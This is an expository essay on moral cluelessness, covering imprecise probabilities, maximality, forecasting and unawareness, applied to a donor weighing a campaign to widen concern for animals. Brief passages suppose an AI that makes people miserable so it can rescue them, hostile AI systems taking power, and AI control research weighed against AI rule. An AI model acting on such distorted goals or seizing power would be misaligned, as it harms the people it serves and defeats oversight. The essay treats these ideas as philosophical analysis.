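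According to Buhler, a campaign that makes Sentientia possible also makes Reversomelas possible. Defenders of the campaign have to argue that better values will eventually shrink the farming of small animals, greatly improve their conditions, or help wild animals and digital minds enough to make up for the harm. One commenter on the post doubts that advocates contribute much to the problem, since environmental concerns, new technology and the popularity of sushi all seem to matter more. Vegans also oppose eating shrimp, so their message might even reduce the harm.

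DiGiovanni has a different objection to the idea of a temporary setback. The extra suffering comes soon and by a route we understand fairly well, while the benefits come later and depend on a longer and less familiar chain of events. Advocates have already been surprised more than once, for instance by the fact that cutting beef production can shift demand to smaller animals and increase the number of wild animals living on former pasture. There may be other routes to harm that nobody has noticed yet.

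A wider moral circle could increase suffering even when people care about the right beings and know how they feel. Many ethical views favour creating more beings as long as their lives are good enough, so someone who comes to care about digital minds may want to create as many happy ones as possible. Vinding imagines a society that will accept one day of the worst suffering in exchange for ten years of the greatest happiness. If it creates 10<sup>30</sup> beings who each live for a century, it can allow more than 10<sup>28</sup> years of that suffering.

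Vinding still thinks that widening the moral circle is quite beneficial in expectation, but he considers it less reliable than persuading people to prioritize reducing suffering, and he thinks it best to do both. He argues mostly from what popular ethical views imply, not from studies of how people with wide moral circles behave. Someone who believes that great happiness can outweigh great suffering will see his imagined society as a success.

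### Half-learned values and threats

*The hidden complexity of "moral circles"* describes an AI system that learns to value helping but misunderstands what help is for. It concludes that it should help as often as possible, and that it can only help people who are badly off. It would then make people miserable in order to rescue them, and a universe without such a system would be far better. An AI system indifferent to everyone might do terrible damage, but it would have no reason to make people miserable so it could help them.

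Concern for animals is also too vague to be a complete instruction. According to *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?*, future AI systems might produce meat from cell cultures, from animal bodies without brains, or from conscious animals designed to enjoy life in a factory farm. People who care about animals would disagree fiercely about the last option. If AI designers have to choose an answer before AI systems take over such decisions, they may lock in a mistake.

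Concern can also invite threats. A kidnapper has leverage only if someone wants the hostage back. Similarly, a civilisation that cares about digital minds gives its rivals a reason to threaten to create and torture them. Anthis lists threats among the possible causes of astronomical suffering, as do Anthis and Paez, who also mention computer hardware built to produce as much suffering as possible.

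Suppose that without concern for digital minds, exploitation would cause 1,000 units of suffering. Concern reduces this to 100, but creates a 1% chance that a rival carries out a threat causing another 100,000 units. The expected total is 100 + 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,100, which is worse than the 1,000 without concern. If the chance is 0.5% instead, the expected total is 600, which is much better than without concern.

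Nobody knows which of these figures is nearer the truth. A caring civilisation would also try to prevent torture, and if its rivals knew that it never gave in to threats, they would have less to gain by threatening it. The concerns about half-learned values and blackmail rest on reasoning alone, and there is no data on how often advanced civilisations would face either. Together they probably justify lowering q<sub>2</sub> a little, though they could matter more to someone who thinks the worst outcomes are vastly worse than ordinary exploitation.

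### Survival and power

The campaign could also affect whether humanity survives. Let p be the chance of survival and V the value of the future if it survives, counting extinction as zero. If the campaign improves that future by v and changes the chance of survival by e, its expected value is about p × v + e × V.

Suppose p is 0.8, V is a million units and v is one unit. If the campaign has the side effect of reducing the chance of survival by one in a million, its expected value is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. But if the future would be bad, and V is minus a million, the same side effect raises the campaign's expected value to 0.8 + 1 = 1.8. Anthis thinks the future's expected value is close to zero, which would make the side effect unimportant.

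It is hard to say whether the campaign would have such a side effect. According to *The hidden complexity of “moral circles”*, attitudes to animals are unlikely to have much influence on extinction, though concern for future generations might. The campaign could have a more direct effect by drawing money away from AI alignment. In 2016, the leading animal charities had a combined budget of about $7.5 million, while all work on AI alignment received about $6.6 million, so a few large donors switching from one cause to the other could have made a noticeable difference. But donors who would otherwise have left their money in the bank would take nothing from alignment research.

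The campaign might also change who holds power. If voters come to see animal protection as one party's cause, the campaign may win or lose that party an election, with consequences for war and AI policy. An AI company that accepts higher costs to protect digital minds may fall behind one that doesn't, as we would expect from Vallinder's account of competition between groups. The campaign would then have improved the values of the most careful people but shifted power from them to the least careful. The opposite effects are also plausible. For example, a company with a reputation for kindness may attract better staff.

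### Doubts about facts and doubts about values

Whether a change in survival is good or bad depends on whether V is positive. Kruus (2025) argues in *Axiological Cluelessness* that we may have no idea whether it is. *Strong axiological cluelessness* is complete ignorance about the net value of the future beginning thousands of years from now, with symmetrical evidence for its being good and its being bad. *Weak axiological cluelessness* is ignorance deep enough that we should allow for it in our decisions.

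Kruus argues mainly from the poor record of forecasters. In Philip Tetlock's twenty-year study, the accuracy of experts' predictions about politics and economics fell to little better than chance about five years out. Estimates of the value of survival often assume that people will have good lives for 100 million years or more. Kruus says that if we know nothing about lives that far in the future, we should give a good future and a bad one a probability of 50% each, which makes the expected value of the long-term future zero.

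In one example, a health programme costing $250 billion reduces biological extinction risk. Under strong cluelessness, it does worse than the best global health charities on five of six estimates. If the chance of a good future is 50.1% instead of 50%, it does better than them on four of the six. So very small differences in probability can change which option looks best, as with q<sub>2</sub>.

The name refers to axiology, the study of what is valuable, but this kind of cluelessness is mostly doubt about facts. Kruus assumes that the value of the future depends on the welfare of the beings in it, then asks whether we can predict that welfare. Someone who was certain about every moral question could still be unable to predict it.

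Strong axiological cluelessness wouldn't by itself make the campaign worthless either, because making the future better is worthwhile even if we don't know whether it will be good or bad overall. But the difficulty of forecasting does affect q<sub>2</sub>, because we also have to predict what more concern for animals would lead to. If we knew nothing about this, q<sub>2</sub> would be 0.5 and the campaign's expected value would be zero.

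But the donor has definite reasons to expect both good and harm from more concern for animals. The donor's situation is closer to Greaves's complex cluelessness than to the symmetrical kind, so Kruus's 50–50 split doesn't follow.

Doubt about values can remain after all the facts are settled. Anthis and Paez ask whether we should create a new world that has a 99% chance of containing only the best imaginable lives and a 1% chance of containing only the worst. Suppose the good outcome has a value of 1. If the bad outcome is exactly as bad as the good one is good, the expected value of creating the world is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If it is 100 times as bad, the expected value is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. Two people who agree about the probabilities can therefore disagree about whether the expected value is positive or negative.

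This kind of disagreement affects q<sub>2</sub>. Suppose there is a 25% chance that more concern will mainly protect beings who would exist anyway, which is good on nearly any view. Otherwise it will mainly lead people to create many new beings, most of them happy and some in agony. If the donor is 40% confident that this would be good, q<sub>2</sub> is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.55. If reading Vinding's essay reduces that confidence to 27%, q<sub>2</sub> falls to about 0.45, and the campaign's expected value goes from +0.04 to −0.04. The donor has learned nothing new about what will happen, and more trials of leaflets couldn't reverse the change.

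Anthis and Paez suggest dealing with moral uncertainty by weighting each moral theory's verdict by how likely we think the theory is to be true. They use this approach to answer the objection that we might widen the moral circle too far. Suppose a community shares its limited resources with a large new group that turns out not to matter morally. The original members would be seriously wronged, because they would lose resources they had a claim to. Anthis and Paez reply that almost any plausible theory gives sentient beings some weight, so including all of them is safer. They add that communities have historically excluded groups wrongly far more often than they have included them wrongly.

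The first reply is a good reason to give sentient beings some weight, but people who agree on that can still disagree about whether to create more of them. The historical reply has a weakness that Anthis himself comes close to pointing out. He worries that many people in the past would be unhappy with how morality changed after them, such as Westerners in the year 500, who considered gluttony and homosexuality much more serious sins. When we count past mistakes about who matters, we use our own moral circle as the standard, so societies with narrower circles are bound to look mistaken. Some of them also cared more than we do about dead ancestors and spirits, which we could count as the mistake of including things that don't matter. If people in a thousand years decide that insects feel nothing, they will count our concern for insects as the same kind of mistake.

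## Imprecise probabilities and choosing without a best option

In the two-link formula, q<sub>2</sub> is the chance that more concern for animals makes the far future better. The donor's campaign is worth +0.04 times the stakes if q<sub>2</sub> is 0.55, and −0.04 times the stakes if it is 0.45. A donor who knows the arguments on both sides may still find any exact figure for q<sub>2</sub> arbitrary. Some philosophers think such a donor doesn't have a single probability and shouldn't invent one.

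### Beliefs without a single number

Mogensen discusses an example from Daniel Ellsberg in which an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a bet that pays $100 if they draw red to one that pays $100 if they draw black, but also prefer a $100 bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". The first preference makes sense only if black is less likely than red, and the second only if black is more likely, so no single probability for black can explain both. People with both preferences seem to be avoiding bets whose chances they don't know.

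A *representor* is a set of probability functions that together represent a person's imprecise beliefs. Each function gives every possibility an exact probability. For the urn, all the functions give red a probability of 1/3, while their probabilities for black range from 0 to 2/3. For the campaign, suppose the functions put q<sub>2</sub> anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55. The campaign's expected value then ranges from −0.04 to +0.04.

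The donor now needs a rule for choosing without a single expected value. According to *maximality*, an option is permissible unless some alternative has higher expected value on every function in the representor. The donor may therefore either fund the campaign or abstain, because funding has higher expected value on the functions where q<sub>2</sub> is above 0.5 and lower expected value where q<sub>2</sub> is below 0.5.

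Both options can be permissible without being equally good. If they were equally good, any small advantage would break the tie. Suppose the campaign is also certain to help some hens in the next few years, a benefit worth 0.01. Its expected value now runs from −0.03 to +0.05, which includes both losses and gains, so maximality still permits both options. Philosophers call this *insensitivity to mild sweetening*. Only a sure benefit of more than 0.04 would make the campaign better on every probability function.

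Two options are *incomparable* when neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* similarly uses the word for cases where no positive relation, such as "better than", holds between two things. Incomparability favours abstaining no more than acting. *Should you go with your best guess?* suggests that we may have no reason to think most interventions are good, bad or exactly neutral for the far future in expectation. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that a donor should keep the money, or that they should spend it.

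A cautious donor might want a rule that does favour abstaining. One candidate is Γ-maximin, which selects the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Abstaining is worth 0 on every function and the sweetened campaign could be worth as little as −0.03, so the rule favours abstaining. Mogensen objects that rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it. The verdict also depends on setting the value of abstaining at 0. Suppose that without the campaign, the future as a whole is worth −1 on the function where q<sub>2</sub> is 0.55, and 0 where it is 0.45. The lowest value for abstaining is then −1, and the lowest for the campaign is −1 + 0.05 = −0.95. The rule now favours funding the campaign, although the campaign makes exactly the same difference as before.

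### Batkid and the bednets

Mogensen's *Maximal cluelessness* compares the Against Malaria Foundation with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for critically ill children. In 2013, Make-A-Wish let Miles Scott, a boy who had been treated for leukaemia, spend a day as "Batkid" in San Francisco while thousands watched. An average wish costs about $7,500. GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the malaria charity could save a young child's life for about $4,500, so the choice looks easy for anyone who wants to do the most good.

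His argument that it isn't goes roughly like this:

1. On any reasonable probability function, nearly all of the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their long-run effects.
2. The evidence about those effects is so ambiguous that a reasonable representor contains at least one function on which Make-A-Wish comes out ahead.
3. Maximality is the right rule for choosing with a representor.
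4. So someone who cares only about the impartial good isn't required to prefer the malaria charity.

Mogensen supports the first premise by pointing to the stakes of human extinction. If the future may contain astronomical numbers of people, changing the chance of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point can outweigh everything else a donation does. The side effects of bednets that Greaves described could slightly raise or lower that chance.

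He admits he can't prove the second premise. Nobody has a good theory of how widely a person's probabilities should spread given their evidence, and people don't always know exactly what their evidence is. He relies on the intuition that our evidence about the distant future is very poor, and thinks anyone who denies this has the burden of proof.

*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* rejects this kind of burden of proof. If we had to give up every conclusion we couldn't prove to a determined sceptic, we would lose almost all our beliefs, including the belief that there is an external world. The comparison is fair as far as the burden of proof goes, and Mogensen himself compares his argument to sceptical challenges he can't answer. But few people are as confident about how bednets will affect the chance of extinction as they are that tables exist.

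Whether maximality favours the sweetened campaign depends on the range of probabilities in the donor's representor. If the donor's functions put q<sub>2</sub> between 0.50 and 0.60 instead of between 0.45 and 0.55, the campaign is worth between +0.01 and +0.09, and maximality favours it. Greaves and MacAskill have argued that no reasonable degree of imprecision undermines their case for longtermism. To use this reply, even a fairly optimistic donor has to explain why every reasonable function puts q<sub>2</sub> above about 0.49.

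Mogensen claims only that maximality is too plausible to rule out, and he is inclined to believe that effective altruists' usual rankings of charities are correct. But he has no theory of choice that supports those rankings, takes the long run seriously and doesn't understate our uncertainty. He is even more doubtful that anyone is *required* to fund efforts aimed directly at the far future, because no good evidence supports them and none is on the way.

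So maximality permits the donor to fund the campaign, but it would probably permit funding Batkid too. It therefore gives a donor who wants to do as much good as possible little reason to choose the campaign.

### The case for a best guess

Gregory Lewis thinks the donor should estimate q<sub>2</sub> and admit to being unsure. He rejects maximality because a single function can prevent one option from ranking above another, even if that option is better according to all the other functions. He also thinks we usually have some sense of which functions are more reasonable. For example, someone may think the chance of rain tomorrow could be 5% or 70% and still consider one a better estimate.

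Lewis's main evidence comes from geopolitical forecasting. In December 2017, a forecasting website asked whether another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone before 2019. Lewis knew little about the politics of the 27 countries involved, but he guessed 10%. No country did, so he scored 0.02 on a scale where lower is better and always answering 50% would score 0.5. Across many questions he averaged about 0.23, compared with about 0.32 for the median forecaster on the same questions. Someone whose representor ran from 5% to 60% would have had no preference between accepting and declining an even-money bet against a referendum, and might have passed up an excellent bet.

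This is good evidence against refusing to guess about next year, but much weaker evidence about q<sub>2</sub>. Forecasters learn from their mistakes because their questions have answers within months, and they can often start from how frequently similar events have happened. Lewis replies that forecasters also have to apply limited evidence to unfamiliar cases, and that the far future differs only in degree. But Tetlock found that accuracy declines as forecasts look further ahead. An ability to beat chance over one year may disappear entirely over a thousand, and nobody has a record of successful forecasts at that range.

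Lewis has a different explanation of why complex cluelessness is troubling. He says our probabilities in such cases are *fragile*, meaning that they would probably change a lot if we thought for longer. In simple cases they are resilient, because no amount of thought would tell us whether helping the old lady leads to a dictator. Suppose the donor's best guess for q<sub>2</sub> is 0.52, which makes the campaign worth 0.016, not counting the hens. Suppose also that a month of study is equally likely to move the guess to 0.46 or to 0.58. The donor would abstain at 0.46, but at 0.58 the campaign would be worth 0.064. Before subtracting the cost of the study, studying first is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.064 = 0.032, twice as much as acting immediately.

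This is sensible advice for anyone who can make progress by studying, and it fits with imprecise beliefs, since research might narrow a representor. But a representor can also stay wide despite strong evidence, a problem called *belief inertia*. Suppose a representor for a coin of unknown bias includes every possible initial opinion about it. Even after a thousand heads in a row, some function that initially gave a very high probability to the coin favouring tails will still make tails more likely than heads on the next toss. If the donor's representor includes functions that respond this little to evidence, a century of research may not bring them all to the same side of 0.5. Leaving those functions out solves the problem, but the donor then needs some way to decide which ones to exclude.

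Defenders of imprecision can point out that using a single probability has odd results too. A donor whose q<sub>2</sub> is exactly 0.5 should fund the campaign if it makes one extra hen slightly more comfortable. Most people who are torn about the next thousand years wouldn't find the hen's comfort decisive. Their reluctance could be a mistake, but it's hard to describe it as exact indifference.

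### Refusing free money

People with imprecise beliefs can also do badly over a series of choices. Mogensen discusses a case from Adam Elga in which someone knows they will be offered two bets, one shortly after the other. Bet A pays $15 if a claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. Bet B reverses these payoffs. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5.

Suppose the person's probability functions give the claim probabilities from 10% to 80%. The expected value of Bet A then runs from −$5 to +$12.50, and Bet B's from −$7.50 to +$10. Maximality permits declining each bet, so the person can turn down a sure $5 without breaking the rule at any step.

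*Money pumps* are similar, except that the victim ends up paying. Suppose that keeping $1,000 and giving it to the campaign are incomparable for the donor. The donor hands over the money, and the campaign then offers to return $990. If $990 in the bank is also incomparable with a funded campaign, the donor may accept and so lose $10 for nothing. Johan Gustafsson has defended arguments of this type at length. Their usual conclusion is that rational people don't have incomparable options.

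One reply is that the donor can remember past options and refuse anything worse than one already turned down. Having given up $1,000, this donor won't take the $990. Whether a choice is permissible then depends on past choices, which some people find strange. Another reply applies maximality to whole plans. Taking both of Elga's bets is better than taking neither under every probability function, so declining both is an impermissible plan, even though declining either bet on its own is permissible. As Mogensen notes, anyone who calls declining both irrational has to deny that a series of choices is rational whenever each choice in it is.

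Judging whole plans could help a donor with several projects. Suppose another project is worth +0.05 where q<sub>2</sub> is 0.45 and −0.03 where it is 0.55, the reverse of the sweetened campaign's values. Funding both is worth +0.02 on every probability function, so it is clearly better than funding neither. But it is hard to find two projects whose unknown effects offset each other this neatly.

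### Hare's boxes and the two careers

Caspar Hare's *Take the Sugar* (2010) raises a different puzzle, about people who have no preference between two things and still have none when one of them becomes slightly better. Suppose you can't rank a holiday in the mountains against a course of piano lessons, and adding a dollar to either wouldn't give you a preference. Someone tosses a coin to decide which prize goes in the left box and which in the right, then adds a dollar to the left box without showing you how the coin landed.

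Both boxes give you an even chance of either prize, and the left one also has a dollar, so it seems you should take the left box. But if you knew how the coin had landed, you would be comparing, say, a holiday plus a dollar against piano lessons, and you would have no preference. You know in advance that learning the result would remove your preference for the left box, whichever way the coin had landed, so it is odd to have that preference now.

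Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, turn a similar puzzle into an argument that nothing is incomparable. Suppose the life of an artist and the life of a banker are incomparable, and a small raise for the artist doesn't change that. A fair coin decides the careers of two people, Ann and Ben:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Ann is an artist, Ben is a banker | Ann is a banker, Ben is an artist |
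| Lottery 2 | Both are artists with a small raise | Both are bankers |

Lottery 2 looks better for each of them. Ann and Ben each have an even chance of either career in both lotteries, but in Lottery 2 the artist's career comes with a raise. A principle that the paper calls Personal Good then implies that Lottery 2 is better overall.

Yet no possible outcome of Lottery 2 is better than any possible outcome of Lottery 1. Two artists with a raise and two bankers are each incomparable with one artist and one banker. According to Negative Dominance, one lottery is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. Lottery 2 is then both better and not better, so the assumption that the two lives are incomparable must be false.

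Tarsney and colleagues accept that incomparability can still be defended, most naturally by rejecting Negative Dominance. Someone who cares fundamentally about individuals may regard overall value as a mere summary of what is good for each person. A principle based only on overall outcomes can then fail to reflect that Lottery 2 gives both Ann and Ben better prospects. The two principles also conflict in some cases with infinitely many possible outcomes, even if everything is comparable, so at least one of them probably has exceptions anyway. In a paper of his own, Lederman instead explores keeping Negative Dominance for people with incomplete preferences, and shows that this is consistent if he gives up Independence, a standard axiom of decision theory.

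The argument concerns outcomes that can't be ranked even when we know everything about them. A donor with imprecise probabilities may be able to rank every possible future and be unsure only how likely each one is. In that case, maximality gives a clear answer to both puzzles. Whatever values a function assigns to the two prizes, the left box is worth their average plus a dollar. Lottery 2 is also better than Lottery 1 on every function. Followers of maximality should therefore take the dollar and choose Lottery 2, so they must reject the analogue of Negative Dominance for options whose value is imprecise.

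For the same reason, a sweetener can settle a choice when the uncertain parts of the two options are the same on every probability function. A donor who has already decided on the campaign can choose the cheaper of two equally good printers, but a discount on leaflets doesn't help them decide whether to campaign.

### Preference by degrees

In June 2026, Tremlett and Aldred (2026, *Announcing*) invited essays responding to DiGiovanni's argument that consequences nobody has thought of leave impartial altruists without guidance. They offered up to $50,000 for an original solution or a critique decisive enough to move the debate. That August, Aldred and Tremlett (2026, *Results*) reported 76 entries. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, who has also written on imprecise beliefs. They awarded the ordinary prizes but not the large one, because no essay had significantly changed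 their minds.

Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), one of the essays that shared second place, argues against maximality. Vinding imagines a group of beings who will otherwise suffer torture for life. An act might prevent all of it, but on the most pessimistic probability function it adds a nanosecond of torture. Maximality therefore permits doing nothing. If slight new evidence then changes the pessimistic estimate to a nanosecond less torture, maximality requires the act. Vinding thinks such slight evidence shouldn't make so much difference, especially since nobody can say exactly where the boundaries of a representor lie.

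He proposes that preferences should come in degrees. If one option is better on every function, we should prefer it fully. Otherwise, the degree to which we should prefer A to B is

(midpoint of A − midpoint of B) ÷ (half-width of A + half-width of B),

where the midpoint and half-width describe each option's range of expected values. The sweetened campaign runs from −0.03 to +0.05, so its midpoint is 0.01 and its half-width is 0.04. Abstaining is worth exactly 0. The donor should therefore prefer the campaign to degree 0.01/0.04 = 0.25. Without the benefit for hens the degree would be 0, and if the long-run effects ran from −0.4 to +0.4 it would be 0.025. Uncertainty about the far future weakens the near-term case for the campaign but never quite removes it.

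Vinding takes this to mean that donors can support the options with the best justification, in proportion to how strong that justification is. A value intervention would deserve some support if its possible benefits are larger than its possible harms. He is more confident about research to improve our estimates than about any particular campaign.

He doesn't claim that this formula is the best one, and it has serious problems. Clifton's main worry is that the edges of our representors are hopelessly fuzzy. If the donor's lowest q<sub>2</sub> is 0.42 instead of 0.45, the sweetened campaign's expected value ranges from −0.054 to +0.05, with a midpoint of −0.002, and the donor should slightly prefer to abstain. Few people could tell whether 0.42 or 0.45 is the lowest reasonable figure. Vinding accepts that there will be no clear answer when the degree is near 0, but expects fewer such cases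 than maximality leaves undecided. He may be right in general, but that helps little with a campaign whose good and bad effects look about equally large.

Clifton also objects that facts the donor can't influence may reverse the preference. Suppose there is a distant civilisation that the campaign won't affect, and the representor has three extreme functions:

| | q<sub>2</sub> = 0.45, civilisation worth 10 | q<sub>2</sub> = 0.55, civilisation worth 0 | q<sub>2</sub> = 0.45, civilisation worth −10 | Midpoint |
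|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the campaign | 9.97 | 0.05 | −10.03 | −0.03 |
| Abstain | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |

The campaign makes the same difference on each function as before, but abstaining now has the higher midpoint. Vinding replies that it may be right to compare the ranges of total outcomes, and that such reversals occur only where maximality gives no ranking. Even so, it's hard to see why the donor should have to study a civilisation that will be the same either way. Clifton prefers the midpoint of the *differences* between two options, which remains 0.01 here. The drawback of this rule is that it can rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

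Mogensen wasn't sure what a degree of preference means. Maximality is a rule for whether we should prefer A to B, and that question seems to need a yes or a no. A commenter on the essay made the related point that if each function in a representor is just one admissible way of interpreting the evidence, nothing makes a function in the middle more trustworthy than one at the edge. Vinding answers that if we can tell plausible functions from implausible ones, we can probably also tell more plausible ones from less plausible ones. If so, the donor should use this extra information directly, and the midpoint is only a rough substitute for it.

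### Ruling out options that are never best

Elliott Thornley won first prize for an essay that accepts imprecise beliefs but tries to get more guidance out of them. Suppose a representor contains two functions and all the compromises between them, and three options have these expected values:

| | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| Even lottery over A and B | 5 | 5 |

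If only A, B and C are available, maximality permits all three, because A and B each do better than C on one function and worse on the other. But C isn't the best option on either function. If you toss a coin and do A on heads and B on tails, your expected value is 5 on every function, which beats C. So maximality rules out C once the lottery is available.

Aldred and Tremlett include Clifton's account of the general result that, under standard assumptions, if an option is best on no function, some lottery beats it. One of those assumptions is that the set of functions includes compromises between them. If C were worth 6 on both functions, it would be worse than A on one and B on the other, but no lottery over A and B is worth more than 6 on both. With compromises included, C would be best on the function halfway between the two, where A and B are each worth 5.

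Thornley concludes that it is wrong to choose an option that is not best on any function, and permissible to choose one that is uniquely best on at least one. This resembles what Mogensen calls the *liberal rule*, which permits only options that are best on some function. Mogensen noticed that this rule might forbid giving to Make-A-Wish. On a function where bednets do harm by increasing the population, family planning would probably be better than granting a wish. If some option is also better than granting a wish on every other function, Make-A-Wish is never best.

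By the same reasoning, Thornley's rule would forbid a donor to abstain but permit either of two value campaigns, even though they have opposite aims. If spreading concern for animals is harmful where q<sub>2</sub> is 0.45, then a campaign to *reduce* concern should do good there. Suppose such a campaign would be worth +0.04 where q<sub>2</sub> is 0.45, −0.04 where it is 0.55, and nothing in the near term. The original campaign, with its benefit for hens, is worth −0.03 and +0.05. Tossing a coin to choose between the campaigns is worth +0.005 on every function, so it beats abstaining.

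In practice, the donor has many other options, and abstaining usually means keeping the money for something else, which might be best on some function. A campaign against animals would also do harm in the near term. If this harm cancelled the hens' benefit, the coin toss would be worth exactly 0 and would no longer beat abstaining. Still, the example shows that being best on some function is only a weak reason to choose an option, which is Clifton's main doubt about the proposal. Continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be the best option on one function and terrible on another, on which it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause in AI development. He doesn't want such weak support to override other plausible moral views.

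Clifton also doubts that we can tell which options are never best. Thornley suggests comparing an option with its neighbours. Giving exactly $5 to Make-A-Wish is probably never best, because no amount of reflection on our present evidence would show that $5 does more good than both $4.99 and $5.01. But this test might rule out almost every donation, and an option can fail to beat both neighbours without being worse than either. Thornley answers that extreme options are easier to defend, since someone who gives everything can't give a cent more. Even then, we could ask whether giving everything a millisecond later would be better.

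Finally, Clifton isn't convinced that people with imprecise beliefs have to prefer the lottery. Once the coin lands on heads, the choice is between A, worth 10 on one probability function and 0 on the other, and C, worth 4 on both. Maximality permits either, so the person no longer has any reason to go through with the plan. Someone who dislikes this could reject the lottery, but would then pass up an option that is better on every function.

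Thornley says his rule takes clueless people almost back to where they began, because they can pick a function in their representor and maximise expected value on it. He has since accepted that "almost" may be too strong. Someone with a single probability for q<sub>2</sub> thinks one of the two campaigns is better and must use the same probability next time. Under Thornley's rule, however, the donor could pick 0.55 this year and pay for leaflets about hens, then pick 0.45 next year and pay for leaflets against them.

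## Consequences nobody has thought of

A donor who can't settle on a value for q<sub>2</sub> still knows some of the things it depends on. For example, more concern for animals might lead people to protect digital minds, or it might lead them to take insect farms to other planets. William Wilberforce also cared about animals, but he couldn't have considered either possibility because he didn't know about computers or spaceships. The donor is probably unaware of other possibilities that matter just as much.

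*Unawareness* means not having conceived of some possible outcomes, or having conceived of them only coarsely. Wilberforce had never conceived of digital minds. The donor has conceived of a future in which most people care about animals, but that description fits Sentientia, Reversomelas and countless other futures, some wonderful and some terrible. Nobody can say what such a future is worth, because that depends on far too many details to fill in.

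This differs from ordinary uncertainty. Suppose act A would save one more life than act B in one situation, B would save two more lives than A in another, and the first situation is three times as likely. A is then better in expectation, because 3 × 1 is more than 1 × 2. Someone who can't list the situations, or can't say how many lives are at stake in each, can't do this calculation.

Greaves and MacAskill give the example of altruists in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future. The most important consideration for them was probably the benefits of science, and so the value of hastening the scientific and industrial revolutions, but this wouldn't have occurred to them. They might instead have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force. That is a value intervention, and they could have defended it much as the donor defends the campaign. They believed their values were right,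 and converts would pass them on to their children.

However, the example involves two kinds of mistake, one about consequences and one about values. If welfare on Earth is what matters, these altruists went wrong because they didn't know what science could do. But they may have succeeded if saving souls is what matters, in which case modern philosophy did the damage. Most people today find forced conversion appalling partly because their values differ from the altruists' values, so the example is weaker evidence about unawareness than it looks. It should still worry the donor, who could be making both mistakes.

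### The three premises

DiGiovanni set out his argument in a series of posts in 2025 and restated it in June 2026. It has three premises:

1. **Normative.** To justify preferring act A to act B for the sake of the impartial good, we need to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
2. **Conceptual.** If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no good grounds for expecting this idealised verdict to favour A, to favour B or to be a tie.
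3. **Empirical.** Because of unawareness, our understanding of any two acts is that coarse.

He concludes that nobody is justified in preferring one act over another on these grounds. People who think we should always settle on precise probabilities, or at least on a best guess, reject the conceptual premise. Many other critics accept it for some imaginable cases but deny that our situation is that bad.

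Several critics took the argument to be more extreme than it is, and in September 2026 DiGiovanni clarified what he doesn't claim. He doesn't require anyone to *know* the idealised verdict, and the expectation can be rough and informal. He accepts that impartial altruists have some reasons to prefer one act to another, and denies only that the balance of reasons favours either. Nor does he argue from the bare possibility of hidden harms. He thinks we have plenty of information about what we might be missing, such as the record of past surprises, but that it is unclear which act this information favours.

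He would agree that people who care about animals tend to treat them better, and that this is a reason to fund the campaign. So to answer him, the donor has to show that this reason outweighs the reasons against funding it, including reasons to suspect harms that nobody has described.

### A range of expected values

DiGiovanni adapts expected value to unawareness in four steps:

1. List the outcomes you are aware of, and add a *catch-all* for everything you haven't thought of.
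2. Describe some more specific versions of each outcome.
3. Give each version a value, and collect all the ways of dividing the probability among the versions that your evidence allows.
4. Calculate the expected value for each of these ways. The result is a range.

Suppose the donor considers just one outcome, that most people come to care about animals. It has two versions, Sentientia, worth 10, and Reversomelas, worth −5. If the evidence allows any probability for Sentientia between 20% and 80%, the campaign's expected value ranges from 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2 to 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7. If abstaining is worth 0, the donor can't rank it against the campaign under maximality, the rule DiGiovanni applies.

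More detailed descriptions of the future might narrow the range of how good or bad it could be, but the number of possible descriptions grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether scientists can tell which computer programs feel pain, have 1,024 possible combinations of answers. Each combination still includes futures that differ enormously in value.

The catch-all is even harder to evaluate. DiGiovanni gives the example of a campaign for the welfare of digital minds, which is itself a value intervention. Suppose its supporters realise that the campaign could help hostile AI systems take power by winning them human sympathy. This ought to affect what they believe about the possibilities they still haven't noticed, but how much depends on how they came to notice this one. People who are eager to act may mostly think of reasons for acting, while cautious people may mostly think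 of dangers. People's ideas also depend on what they happen to read and whom they talk to. The possibilities we know about are therefore probably a biased sample, and it isn't clear which way the bias goes overall.

### Good goals and effective means

An intervention can fail because its goal is bad or because it doesn't advance its goal. DiGiovanni credits Anni Leskelä with a term for avoiding each failure. A goal has *outcome robustness* if achieving it would make the future better, all things considered. An act has *implementation robustness* if it advances its goal in expectation, without side effects that outweigh the progress. In the two-link formula, the goal of raising concern for animals is outcome-robust if q<sub>2</sub> is reliably above 0.5. The campaign is implementation-robust only if q<sub>1</sub> is reliably above 0.5 and its side effects are small or harmless.

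DiGiovanni's main example is research on AI control, meaning ways to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they have bad goals. He divides the future according to whose values become locked in, then shows how the numbers determine whether the research is good or bad on balance. In each pair below, only the feature in the second column changes.

| What the research does | What changes | Effect on the value of the future |
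|---|---|---|
| Makes rule by AI systems 2 points less likely and rule by benevolent humans 1 point more likely | Benevolent human rule is worth 2.0, against 0.7 for AI rule | +0.0058 |
| The same | Benevolent human rule is worth only 0.2 | −0.0122 |
| Makes AI rule 0.2 points less likely | All of that probability goes to benevolent human rule | +0.0010 |
| The same | Four fifths of it goes to other, mildly bad futures | −0.0003 |

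The first pair tests outcome robustness and the second tests implementation robustness. DiGiovanni says he made up the numbers, because he thinks nobody can do better. The table shows that anyone who calls research on AI control beneficial is relying on similar guesses, whether or not they write them down. It can't show that the research might be harmful, because its numbers are made up.

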